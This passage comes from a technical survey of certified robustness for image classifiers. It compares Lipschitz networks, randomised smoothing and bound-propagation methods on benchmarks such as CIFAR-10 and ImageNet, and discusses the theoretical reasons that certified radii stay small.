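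LipShiFT has the smallest gap, probably because its certified radii are too large. Menon and colleagues multiply L by 1 − p, where p is the dropout rate during training. They used PyTorch, which leaves values unscaled after training, so the finished network's Lipschitz constant is not smaller by that factor. At p = 0.6, the certified radii would be 2.5 times too large. In their tests, certified accuracy rose with the dropout rate, which they attribute to the scaling. AutoAttack didn't expose the problem because accuracy under attack stayed above certified accuracy.

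Outdated results can also mislead. Menon and colleagues list 65.8% certified accuracy for an SLL network on CIFAR-10, while *LipNeXt* lists 64.8% for the same model. The higher figure probably predates a correction to SLL's code, which Araujo, Havens and colleagues (2023) describe in an erratum to *A Unified Algebraic Perspective on Lipschitz Neural Networks*.

Networks trained with interval bounds have even smaller gaps between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack in ℓ∞. Lai and colleagues list 62.6% and 65.8% for SABR at 2/255, and 35.3% and 35.4% for IBP at 8/255. A better verifier could therefore add only about 0.1 percentage points to IBP's certified accuracy.

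They also attacked BRONet in ℓ∞, although its certificates are in ℓ2. At 2/255 it kept 68.8% accuracy, more than SABR. An ℓ2 certificate would need a radius of 0.43 to cover every such change, and BRONet certifies less than 42.5% of the images at that radius. Its robustness to ℓ∞ changes may be much better than its certificates can show. At 8/255, however, its accuracy under attack fell to 21.0%, well below IBP's.

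### Certified and adversarially trained networks

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that ranks networks by their accuracy under AutoAttack. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) gives the leading results as of July 2026. All three leaders in the table use MeanSparse, a 2024 method that modifies a network after training.

| Dataset, norm and ε | Leader's clean accuracy | Leader under AutoAttack | Certified accuracy of another network |
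|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.3% | 40.4% (SortNet) |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | 95.5% | 87.3% | 57.0% (denoised smoothing) |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | 78.8% | 62.1% | No comparable result |

LipNeXt has a certified accuracy of 55.8% at an ℓ2 radius of 0.42. Its certified accuracy at 0.5 can be no higher, because certified accuracy cannot rise as the radius grows. On ImageNet, an ℓ2 certificate would need a radius of 6.1 to cover ℓ∞ changes of 4/255, but the largest LipNeXt certifies only 22.4% of images at a radius of 1.

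The comparison exaggerates the difference because it sets an upper estimate against a guaranteed minimum. Even so, to bring the leader down to SortNet's certified accuracy, a new attack would have to make it misclassify nearly half of the CIFAR-10 images it still gets right under AutoAttack at 8/255. Most of the difference is real for the IBP-trained networks, since their accuracy under attack is also only about 35%.

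A model by Bartoldson and colleagues held the record at 8/255 in 2024. Brau and colleagues report that it reached 74% robust accuracy after training on 300 million generated images with more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. Bartoldson and colleagues' scaling law predicted a plateau near 90%, which would take about 10³⁰ operations to reach, roughly a billion times as many. The leaderboard has changed little since. Bunzel notes that its newest model dates from 2024, so stronger networks may exist that it doesn't list.

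Bunzel's main complaint is that robustness papers rarely report the accuracy of an ordinary network. The best ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier in the comparison reaches 99.5%, 5.9 points above the ℓ∞ leader. LipNeXt reaches 92.7% with generated data, 6.8 points below the ordinary classifier, although it certifies much smaller changes. On ImageNet, the robust leader trails the best ordinary model by 12.2 points, and the largest LipNeXt trails that model by 34. Architecture explains part of the difference. When Bunzel compared each robust network with an ordinary one of the same or a similar design, the average gap was between 3.5 and 17.5 points, depending on the benchmark.

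### Threats outside the guarantee

Many changes that preserve an image's meaning are very large in ℓ2 distance. If the left half of a CIFAR-10 image is black and the right half is white, shifting it horizontally by one pixel changes 96 values from one extreme to the other. The ℓ2 distance is 9.8, about 70 times a radius of 36/255. Rotations can also produce large ℓ2 changes, and Cullen and colleagues say ordinary certificates are unlikely to cover such geometric attacks.

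A sticker or patch changes a few pixels by a lot. If a 5-by-5-pixel patch shifts each of its 75 values by 0.5, the change has an ℓ2 norm of 4.3 and an ℓ∞ norm of 0.5, far beyond what either kind of certificate covers. Patch attacks need their own guarantees, such as CrossCert, which certifies that a system will detect patches within its threat model.

Certificates also take the trained weights as given. Someone who poisons the training data can teach a network to answer "bird" whenever a certain mark appears. On an image with the mark, the certificate then shows that the answer "bird" is stable. A certificate for the unmarked image rules out this attack if adding the mark changes the image by less than the certified radius, but a visible mark usually changes it by more. Certificates also don't protect against theft of the model.

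Finally, a certificate can cover a confident error, because it shows only that the prediction is stable.

### Do certificates provide security?

Cullen and colleagues criticise the proofs less than how people understand them. For a deployed model, a certified radius is only a distance within which the predicted class stays the same, although researchers often describe it as the distance within which no adversarial example exists. The input may already be an adversarial example, in which case the certificate shows only that nearby inputs get the same wrong class. They conclude that a certificate alone does not show whether someone has attacked the input, and that talk of "guarantees" may lead organisations to neglect other defences, a likely result they call "security theater".

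They also argue that publishing certificates can help attackers. A certified radius shows where adversarial examples can't be, so an attacker can skip that region. They therefore recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model.

Brau and colleagues define certification as a claim about stability alone, and they write that no current approach comes close to certifying correctness.

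Certificates carry some information about attacks when the size of the attacker's change is limited. Suppose an image lies 0.3 from the decision boundary and an attacker moves it straight across by 0.5. The attacked image is then at most 0.2 from the boundary. It may receive a certificate for a small radius, but not for 0.5, because the original image lies within that distance and has a different prediction. For any two images with different predictions, the certified radii can't add up to more than the distance between the images.

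A certified radius larger than the attacker's limit therefore proves that no attack within that limit changed the prediction. Cullen and colleagues call the idea that attacked inputs receive smaller certificates "only a heuristic, with no theoretical backing". The argument above provides that backing when the attacker's limit is known. The network may still have misclassified the original image.

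Publishing certified radii can help an attacker who sees only the model's answers, for example by revealing which inputs are likely to be easier to attack. It doesn't help someone who has the weights of a Lipschitz network, because they can compute every radius anyway. Neither attacker can change the prediction within the radius, so the guarantee doesn't depend on secrecy. Hiding radii from outside users is still a sensible precaution because it takes little effort.

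The warning about false confidence is harder to test. Cullen and colleagues support it by analogy with differential privacy, where a formal guarantee can be used as advertising, rather than with evidence about people who use certified models. They also acknowledge that partial protection is still an improvement. The definition that Brau and colleagues use is mathematically sound, but it doesn't determine how a buyer will understand the word "certified". Stating the norm, ε and the excluded threats beside the accuracy would address much of the concern.

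### Detecting attacked inputs

The argument about radii leads to a detector that refuses every input whose certified radius is below ε. If L is valid, the detector will refuse every attack within ε that changes a correct prediction, but it will also refuse many unaltered images. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* tests this on a SortNet for CIFAR-10. Both versions in the table caught every successful attack.

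| ε (ℓ2) | Clean images refused, new margin test | Clean images refused, SortNet's own radii |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10.5% | 22.0% |
| 0.3 | 31.5% | 59.0% |
| 0.5 | 58.5% | 86.0% |
| 1.0 | 95.0% | 100% |

Both versions compare the margin with a constant times ε, so the detection argument can't explain the lower refusal rates. The new test uses √2 as that constant, but SortNet limits each score's sensitivity separately, so a valid test has to use 2. The refusal rates from SortNet's own radii are the safer guide to how many clean images a valid test will reject.

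The same paper adapts the method to ordinary pretrained networks by estimating L near each input. On a standard VGG16 for CIFAR-10, the detectors caught every attack tested, but they refused about 30% of clean images at ε = 0.1 and about 93% at ε = 0.5. The paper describes 62% to 82% of the attacks on the test set as both caught and formally certified. However, a deployed detector can't certify individual inputs this way, because checking the condition for certification requires the original image, which it doesn't have.

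### Segmentation, object detection and text

Semantic segmentation assigns a class to every pixel, so a useful certificate limits how many pixels an adversary can change. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (Massena, Friedrich et al., 2025) derives such a certificate from a Lipschitz network by giving every pixel its own certified radius. Suppose four correctly classified pixels have radii of 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.5, and the perturbation budget ε is 0.25. If each pixel is treated separately, an adversary might change the three with radii below 0.25.

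But the Lipschitz bound limits how far all the scores can move together. Changing the predictions for a group of pixels requires an input change of at least the square root of the sum of their squared radii. This is 0.22 for the two weakest pixels and 0.30 for the three weakest. The adversary can therefore change at most two predictions, which raises the certified pixel accuracy from 25% to 50%. To find the worst case for a whole image, the program sorts the pixels by radius and adds their squared radii, smallest first, until the sum exceeds ε².

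Certifying a 1,024 by 1,024 street scene from the Cityscapes dataset takes less than 0.1 seconds, about 600 times faster than producing comparable certificates with smoothing. The bound is conservative because some of the score changes it allows may not correspond to any real change in the image. Massena and colleagues also extend the method to other measures, such as the share of an important class that the network misses.

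Object detection doesn't yet have an equivalent. Lébé and colleagues obtained no certificates for LipSSD, although most of its layers have a known Lipschitz bound. A detector deletes boxes that overlap a higher-scoring one, so a tiny change in two scores can change which box is kept. Matching predicted boxes to real objects adds another threshold, and the part of LipSSD that predicts box coordinates has no Lipschitz constraint. An attack can remove detections, add false ones or change their labels, and anyone defining a certificate would have to specify which of these it excludes.

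The constraint still helped in practice. With adversarial training on Pascal VOC, a standard detection benchmark, LipSSD scored up to 15 points higher in mean average precision than an ordinary SSD under attacks not used in training.

Brau and colleagues describe a Lipschitz method for text that measures changes by edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions. Its certified radius is a number of edits, which is easier to interpret than an ℓ2 length. They also describe uses of Lipschitz networks that involve no adversary. For example, in simulations of analogue audio circuits, a Lipschitz bound below 1 guarantees that an iterative calculation converges.

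### Choosing a method

The right method depends mostly on the norm, the time available for each prediction and whether the network can still change.

| Situation | Sensible choice | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Fast predictions, small ℓ2 changes | 1-Lipschitz network | Needs its own architecture and training |
| Large pretrained model, ℓ2 changes, ample computing power | Randomised smoothing | Thousands of evaluations per image and a small chance of a false certificate |
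| New network, small ℓ∞ changes | Certified training with interval bounds, then a complete verifier | Low clean accuracy, slow verification |
| Small existing network with fixed weights | Complete verifier | May run out of time, and doesn't make the network more robust |
| Highest accuracy under known attacks, no proof needed | Adversarial training | A better attack may lower the result |

The choice between smoothing and a Lipschitz network can depend on the dataset, since smoothing has a large lead at an ℓ2 radius of 1 on ImageNet but not on CIFAR-10. For ℓ∞ changes of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, SortNet is a better choice than an IBP-trained ReLU network.

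Certification methods also differ in the hardware they need. Cullen and colleagues point out that smoothing's evaluations are independent, so any number of graphics cards can share them, and each needs only enough memory for the model. Propagating bounds may take only one pass, but it needs far more memory for a large network. They also note that the annual verification competition measures running times only for verifiers that propagate bounds. Someone choosing between bound propagation, smoothing and Lipschitz networks therefore has to compare results from separate papers or test the methods on their own data and hardware.

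## Why certified radii stay small

Even the best certified networks leave many images without a useful certificate. On CIFAR-10, the strongest 1-Lipschitz network certifies 55.8% of the test images at an ℓ2 radius of 108/255, and on ImageNet the figure at a radius of 1 is 22.4%. Either the certificates miss robustness that the networks have, or the networks lack it. If they lack it, the cause may be the data, the size of the network, the number of training images or the training itself.

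### Loose certificates or fragile networks

Attacks help distinguish the two explanations. Suppose an image has a certified radius r, and an attack finds a damaging change of length a. The true distance to the decision boundary lies between r and a. If a is barely larger than r, the certificate is nearly exact and the network is fragile at that image. If strong attacks fail far beyond r, the certificate is probably loose, although the attacks may have missed a damaging change.

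Certificates for ordinarily trained networks are very loose. In the small network that Tsuzuku and colleagues examined, the certified radius was about 80 times smaller than the change an attack needed, mostly because of the product bound.

For ReLU networks trained with IBP, by contrast, attacks at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 succeed on nearly every correctly classified image that has no certificate.

1-Lipschitz networks lie in between. BRONet certifies 69.9% of CIFAR-10 images at a radius of 36/255, and AutoAttack reduces its accuracy to 69.7% at 72/255. Even a perfect certifier could not certify 69.9% of the images at 72/255, so at this level of accuracy the looseness of the Lipschitz bound shrinks the certified radius by less than a factor of two.

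Much of the shortfall comes from the network itself rather than from loose certificates. Even perfect certificates could not raise BRONet's certified accuracy at radius 108/255 (0.42) above 62.6%, its accuracy under AutoAttack. The leading adversarially trained network is 87.3% accurate under the same attacks at the larger radius of 0.5.

The reason certified radii stay small is less clear for randomised smoothing, because a particular smoothed classifier may be more robust than we can prove from its vote share. Testing this would require strong attacks on the vote itself.

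### How far apart the classes are

The certified radii of two inputs with different predictions can't add up to more than the distance between the inputs, so the data limit how large the radii can be under any training method.

A network can therefore classify two images from different classes correctly and certify both at radius ε only if the images are at least 2ε apart. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured the smallest ℓ∞ distance between training images of different classes. The last column shows half that distance, which is the largest certified radius that all the images could have at once.

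| Dataset | Usual ε (ℓ∞) | Smallest distance between classes | Half of that distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.369 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.106 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.047 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.090 |

For CIFAR-10, half the smallest distance between training images of different classes is 27/255, more than three times the usual ε of 8/255. The ratio is smallest for SVHN, at 1.5. Distances from test images to training images of other classes were slightly larger in all four datasets. The figures for SVHN and Restricted ImageNet, which contains a subset of the ImageNet classes, leave out a few duplicates with conflicting labels and some very noisy images.

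These ℓ∞ distances are weak evidence about ℓ2 certificates. An ℓ∞ distance of 0.212 guarantees only that the ℓ2 distance is at least 0.212, and half of that, 0.106, is below even the smallest standard test radius, 36/255 (0.14).

Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, trained a 1-Lipschitz network of dense AOL layers to fit the CIFAR-10 training set as robustly as possible. The network had a certified ℓ2 radius of at least 1 on almost all the training images. Since the radii of two images from different classes can't add up to more than the distance between them, almost all such pairs must be at least 2 apart. The distances between classes in the training set therefore allow radii more than twice as large as 108/255.

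Yang and colleagues also prove that a robust and accurate classifier exists whenever the classes are separated. If any two possible images from different classes are at least 2r apart, a classifier can assign each input to the class of the nearest possible image. A change smaller than r leaves an image less than r from its own class and more than r from every other class, so the prediction stays correct.

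Building this classifier requires knowing every image that each class could contain. A finite training set doesn't provide that, and new images from different classes might lie closer together than those in the sample. The theorem therefore rules out close classes as the obstacle on these benchmarks, but it doesn't show that training can find the robust classifier.

### Arguments that robustness must cost accuracy

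In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2019), Tsipras and colleagues constructed data for which no classifier can be both highly accurate and robust. Each input has one strong feature and many weak ones. The strong feature equals the label (1 or −1) in all but a small share of cases. The weak features follow Gaussian distributions whose mean is slightly positive for one class and slightly negative for the other.

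Suppose the strong feature matches the label 95% of the time, and there are 400 weak features with means of ±0.25, depending on the class, and a standard deviation of 1. The average of the weak features has a standard deviation of 0.05, so its sign gives the right label almost every time. But an ℓ∞ adversary with ε = 0.5 can shift every weak feature from one class's distribution to the other's, which makes the average give the wrong label almost every time. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 95% of the time with or without the attack, but getting much above 95% requires the weak features, which the adversary can shift.

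Yang and colleagues reply that the proof needs an adversary who can move each weak feature by at least the full distance between the class means. It also relies on classes that overlap, because the strong feature is noisy and the Gaussians have unlimited tails. Neither condition holds for the image datasets they measured, where ε is well below the distance between classes. They also cite estimates, based on optimal transport, of a lower bound on any classifier's error under attack. The bound was zero for typical perturbation sizes on standard datasets.

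Other researchers have argued that small damaging changes are unavoidable in high dimension. In *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018), Shafahi and colleagues considered images spread over a sphere or a cube, with an upper limit on how densely a class can fill any part of it. In many dimensions, almost every point of such a space lies inside or close to any region that covers at least half of it. So if a classifier assigns at most half of the space to some class, a typical image of that class is either misclassified or close to a point that the classifier assigns to another class. Fawzi and colleagues made a similar argument in 2018 for images that a smooth generator produces from Gaussian noise.

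A simplified version of these arguments gives a prediction that can be compared with real results. Suppose CIFAR-10 images were pure Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.25 in each pixel value, and a classifier divided this cloud equally among ten classes. By the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which rests on the same worst case as the smoothing theorem, a region with probability p keeps at most

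Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ε/0.25)

of its probability at points more than ε from its boundary. With p = 0.1 and ε = 36/255, this is 0.032, or 32% of the region. No such classifier could have a robust accuracy above 32%, in any number of dimensions.

*LipNeXt* reports a certified accuracy of 81.7% at that radius, so CIFAR-10 images don't fill the pixel space in this way. This result doesn't directly contradict the theorem of Shafahi and colleagues, because the theorem's bound weakens as the classes become more concentrated. If real images occupy a tiny part of the cube, their density there is very high, and the theorem no longer rules out robustness.

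Practical training trades accuracy for robustness. Prach and Lampert built a 1-Lipschitz architecture that could do well at either, depending on one loss parameter, but no value of it did well at both. One value gave 93.2% clean accuracy and no certified accuracy at radius 36/255, while another gave 76.8% clean accuracy and 61.7% certified accuracy. Since the architecture can generalise well, its Lipschitz constraint alone doesn't explain the low clean accuracy of certified networks.

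### Network size

In 2021, Bubeck and Sellke proved a "universal law of robustness", which says that fitting data smoothly takes many more parameters than merely fitting it. Suppose a network with p parameters fits n training examples with d input values each, and its mean squared error is below the noise level of the labels by an amount h. Up to logarithmic factors, its Lipschitz constant must then be at least of the order

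L ≳ h·√(nd/p).

With h fixed, keeping L constant takes about nd parameters. For CIFAR-10, nd is 50,000 · 3,072, or about 154 million.

The proof starts from a single function f, chosen independently of the data. For its training error to fall below the noise level by h, the average product of its outputs and the random errors in the labels must be about h. The law assumes that the inputs satisfy isoperimetry, which means that for most inputs, an L-Lipschitz function stays within about L/√d of its average. The average product over n examples is then typically about L/√(nd), and the probability that it reaches h by chance is roughly exp(−h²nd/L²). A network with p parameters can represent about exp(p) meaningfully different functions, again ignoring logarithms. One of them is likely to reach h only if p is at least h²nd/L², which rearranges to the law.

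The theorem requires independent training examples, noisy labels, isoperimetric inputs, and weights whose size grows at most polynomially. The limit on the weights matters because Bubeck and Sellke constructed three-layer networks with unbounded weights that violate the law, according to *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (2026). That paper proves that two-layer networks with a continuous, piecewise linear activation, such as ReLU, obey the law even with arbitrary weights, up to an additional logarithmic factor.

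The law concerns squared error, but *Does Order Matter* (2026) notes that Das and colleagues have extended such results to common classification losses.

Isoperimetry is harder to justify for images. Wu, Huang and Zhang dropped this assumption in *A Law of Robustness Beyond Isoperimetry* (2023) and obtained a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant of order √(n/p) for any data in a bounded region. This bound lacks the factor d, so for a network with 64 million parameters on CIFAR-10 it is only about 0.03.

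*A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (Peter, 2026) keeps the factor d under a weaker assumption that allows heavier tails than isoperimetry does. The full bound holds only if a complexity term Q is at most 61n. Q is at least 3.8 times the number of parameters, so with n = 50,000 images the condition can hold only for networks with about 800,000 parameters or fewer. For much larger networks, the guaranteed lower bound on L is multiplied by a factor of order √(n/Q), which is less than 1, and Peter constructs data for which this loss occurs.

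Even with isoperimetry, 154 million is not the number of parameters needed for the usual test radii, because the law's distances are scaled so that a typical input has a length of about 1. If CIFAR-10 pixel values have a standard deviation of 0.25, a typical image has a length of about 14 after the mean is subtracted. A network that outputs 1 for one class and −1 for the other, with Lipschitz constant L on the law's scale, then has a certified radius of 14/L in pixel units.

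A radius of 108/255 therefore allows L to be as large as 33. With h = 1 and constants ignored, the law requires 154 million divided by 33², or only about 140,000 parameters. The dimension cancels, because a radius r requires n·(r/0.25)² parameters. For ImageNet, with 1.28 million training images and a radius of 1, the same estimate gives about 20 million parameters. Only a radius comparable to the norm of the whole image would require nd parameters.

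At a radius of 36/255, the factor d doesn't help the proof. *The Price of Robustness* (2026) explains that isoperimetry improves on a standard bound for bounded functions only when L is below √(d/c), where c is a constant that depends on the data. With c = 1, this limit is 55 for CIFAR-10, but this radius allows L to be about 98.

These estimates are rough, but they show why billion-parameter models can't settle the question. Such models have far more parameters than the law requires at the radii researchers test, so the law doesn't explain their low certified accuracy. Nothing special seems to happen when a network passes nd parameters, either. Without generated images, LipNeXt's certified accuracy at radius 108/255 on CIFAR-10 fell when the network grew from 64 million to 256 million parameters.

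The law also gives only a necessary condition. Peter cites work by Bombari and colleagues on random-feature models, in which training adjusts only the last layer. Under their measure of sensitivity, these models remained fragile at every size.

The training set provides better evidence about capacity. Prach and Lampert showed that both the dense AOL network and a convolutional CPL network can fit the CIFAR-10 training images robustly, and networks that were too small couldn't do this. At every radius, certified accuracy was much lower on test images than on training images. Capacity therefore does not currently limit certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, although a network that can fit 50,000 images may still be too small to represent the best robust classifier for all images of this kind.

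### Training data

Robust classification can require far more data than ordinary classification. Prach and Lampert prove this with inputs whose first d − 1 coordinates are each 1 or −1, chosen at random. An arbitrary rule assigns a label to each of the 2^(d−1) combinations. The sign of the last coordinate also indicates the label, but its magnitude is a tiny number δ.

A classifier can reach 100% accuracy by reading the sign of the last coordinate, without learning the rule. An adversary can set that coordinate to zero with a change of size δ, so a robust classifier has to use the rule. Because the rule is arbitrary, the training examples give no information about combinations they don't contain. With 50,000 examples and d = 23, the training set covers at most 1.2% of the 4.2 million combinations. On average over all rules, no learning method can reach a robust accuracy above about 51%, even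 though a perfectly robust classifier exists.

CIFAR-10 shares some of this structure. Prach and Lampert split the images into principal components, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the images vary along them. They trained an ordinary network and a 1-Lipschitz network on images rebuilt from only some of the 3,072 components.

| Components kept | Share of variance | Ordinary network, test accuracy | 1-Lipschitz network, certified at 36/255 |
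|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 72% | 43% | 31% |
| 1–512 | 98% | 91% | 61% |
| 1–16 and 513–3,072 | 74% | 86% | 35% |
| All | 100% | 94% | 62% |

Components 513 to 3,072 contain only 2% of the variance, but an ordinary network reached 85% test accuracy using them alone. Adding them to the first 512 raised certified accuracy by only one point. Like the last coordinate in the theorem and the weak features in Tsipras and colleagues' example, they help an ordinary classifier generalise but are too small for a robust one to use. Losing these small components needn't permanently limit robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, though, because a network might learn to rely on the larger features with enough data.

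The gap between training and test images supports this explanation. With all the components, the 1-Lipschitz network certified 93% of the training images and 62% of the test images, so 31 of the 38 percentage points missing on the test set appear only on new images. Adversarial training has the same problem. In Yang and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10, it gave about 93% accuracy on training images and 43.5% on test images under ℓ∞ attacks with ε = 0.031.

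More regularisation recovers part of this loss. When Yang and colleagues added dropout to TRADES, a variant of adversarial training, its test accuracy under attack rose from 48.6% to 52.3%, and the gap between training and test accuracy under attack shrank from 42.7 to 26.5 points. Most of the narrowing came from lower accuracy on the training images, so dropout can't replace additional data.

Prach and Lampert measured the effect of data by training on subsets of CIFAR-10, using proportionally more epochs for smaller subsets to keep the computation constant. Each doubling of the training set added about five percentage points of certified accuracy at a radius of 36/255. Increasing only the computation helped much less, and the benefit faded. Dense and convolutional networks performed almost equally well when trained long enough.

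At that rate, going from 62% to 90% would take 5.6 doublings, or about 2.4 million real images. This is probably optimistic, because across MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, certified accuracy followed an S-shaped curve, rising slowly with very little data, then steadily with each doubling, and more slowly again as it approached 100%. The rate also applies only to a radius of 36/255 and may not hold at larger radii.

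Results with generated images fall short of the simple extrapolation. Adding a million images to the 50,000 real ones amounts to 4.4 doublings, which would add about 22 points if the extrapolation held. Hu, Leino and colleagues gained 8.9 points at a radius of 36/255, from 69.2% to 78.1%. The gain may have been smaller because their network started from a higher accuracy, where the curve may be flatter, and because a network may learn less from generated images than from real ones. In Prach and Lampert's own tests with generated data, the gains also diminished when the network stayed the same size, so more data and larger networks seem to work best together.

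One possible reason for the steady gain per doubling of the training data is that new images bring the nearest training example closer to each test image. Prach and Lampert estimate from these distances that CIFAR-10 has an intrinsic dimension of about 28, meaning that its images behave roughly as if they varied in 28 independent ways. Doubling the data then shortens the distance to the nearest training image by only about 2.5%. Reducing it to about 1 would take at least 10³¹ images. Networks need fewer because they generalise better than a method that copies the label of the nearest training image.

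### One constant for all inputs

A Lipschitz certificate uses the same L everywhere, even though a network may be much flatter around some images than others. In principle, this need not make the radii much smaller. For two classes, the signed distance to the decision boundary (positive on one side, negative on the other) is a 1-Lipschitz function, and its certificate equals the true distance. Brau and colleagues describe networks designed to approximate this function.

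A similar construction works for any number of classes. Let the predicted class's score be the distance from the input to the decision boundary, and set all the other scores to zero. Within one class's region, this distance can't change faster than the input moves. For two inputs in different regions, at distances a and b from the boundary, the score vectors differ by √(a² + b²), which is at most a + b. By the earlier argument about radii, a + b is at most the distance between the inputs. The scores are therefore 1-Lipschitz, and dividing the margin by √2 certifies 71% of the true distance at every input.

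Every classifier has a 1-Lipschitz version that makes the same predictions and whose certified radii are at most 29% smaller than the true distances to the decision boundary. The radii of real networks can fall further short because training doesn't find the scores that achieve this. The certificate underestimates the distance whenever the scores change more slowly on the way to the boundary than the Lipschitz constant allows. This can explain why BRONet's radii may be too small by up to a factor of two.

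For networks without a built-in constraint, local bounds can help much more. In *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025), certified local Lipschitz bounds on MNIST gave a mean radius 6.14 times as large as a trivial bound did. The trivial bound may be far above the true global constant, so this factor doesn't isolate the effect of using one constant for all inputs. In the small network of Tsuzuku and colleagues, replacing the true global constant with the local one increased the radius by a factor of only 1.13.

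### Easy images and optimisation

A network may also give some images much larger margins than necessary. With 256 million parameters and no generated data, LipNeXt certifies 43.3% of CIFAR-10 test images at a radius of 108/255 (about 0.42) but leaves 26.8% uncertified even at 36/255, the smallest radius tested. The distances between images don't force this imbalance, because almost all training images of different classes are at least 2 apart. A radius of 0.42 around one image therefore still leaves room for a radius of up to 1.58 around the other.

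Large margins on easy images therefore hurt only if they use up the network's capacity or dominate its training. Losses that target this problem have had mixed results. Logit annealing improved BRONet on ImageNet but lowered its certified accuracy at radius 108/255 on CIFAR-10 when training already included EMMA. These large margins are probably a smaller problem than the gap between training and test images.

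Optimisation matters more for some ℓ∞ methods. On CIFAR-10, at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, ReLU networks trained with IBP have reached only about 35% certified accuracy, while SortNet reaches 40.4%. The classes are far enough apart for both methods, so the lower figure must be partly due to the restrictions IBP training places on the network and the difficulty of training with tighter bounds.

1-Lipschitz networks can fit the CIFAR-10 training images robustly, but optimisation is slow. Prach and Lampert trained for 3,000 epochs without data augmentation to achieve this. After a short run, a network that needs more training can therefore be mistaken for one that is too small.

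ImageNet may have a different bottleneck. *LipNeXt* gains certified accuracy with every increase in width, without extra images, which suggests that network size still matters there. Measuring certified accuracy on the training images would help test this. If it is low, the network needs more capacity or better optimisation, but if it is high and test accuracy is still low, more data or stronger regularisation is likely to help more.
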